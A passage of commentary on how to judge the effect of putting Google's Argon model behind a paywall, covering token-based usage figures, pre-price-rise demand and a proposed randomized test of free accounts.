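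Companies often report API use as the number of tokens their models process. Argon uses many tokens per task, so Google's total could rise sharply without any new customers. Developers also had a reason to run large jobs in November, before the price doubled, so a fall in December wouldn't necessarily mean they had lost interest.

None of these totals isolates the effect of the paywall. Google could measure it better by giving a random group of free accounts a few Argon prompts a week and a similar group none, then comparing the share of each group that subscribes or stops using Gemini. It could also check how many AI Plus subscribers moved up to AI Pro after 13 October, and how many trial users of Antigravity started paying once they learned that Argon wasn't included.
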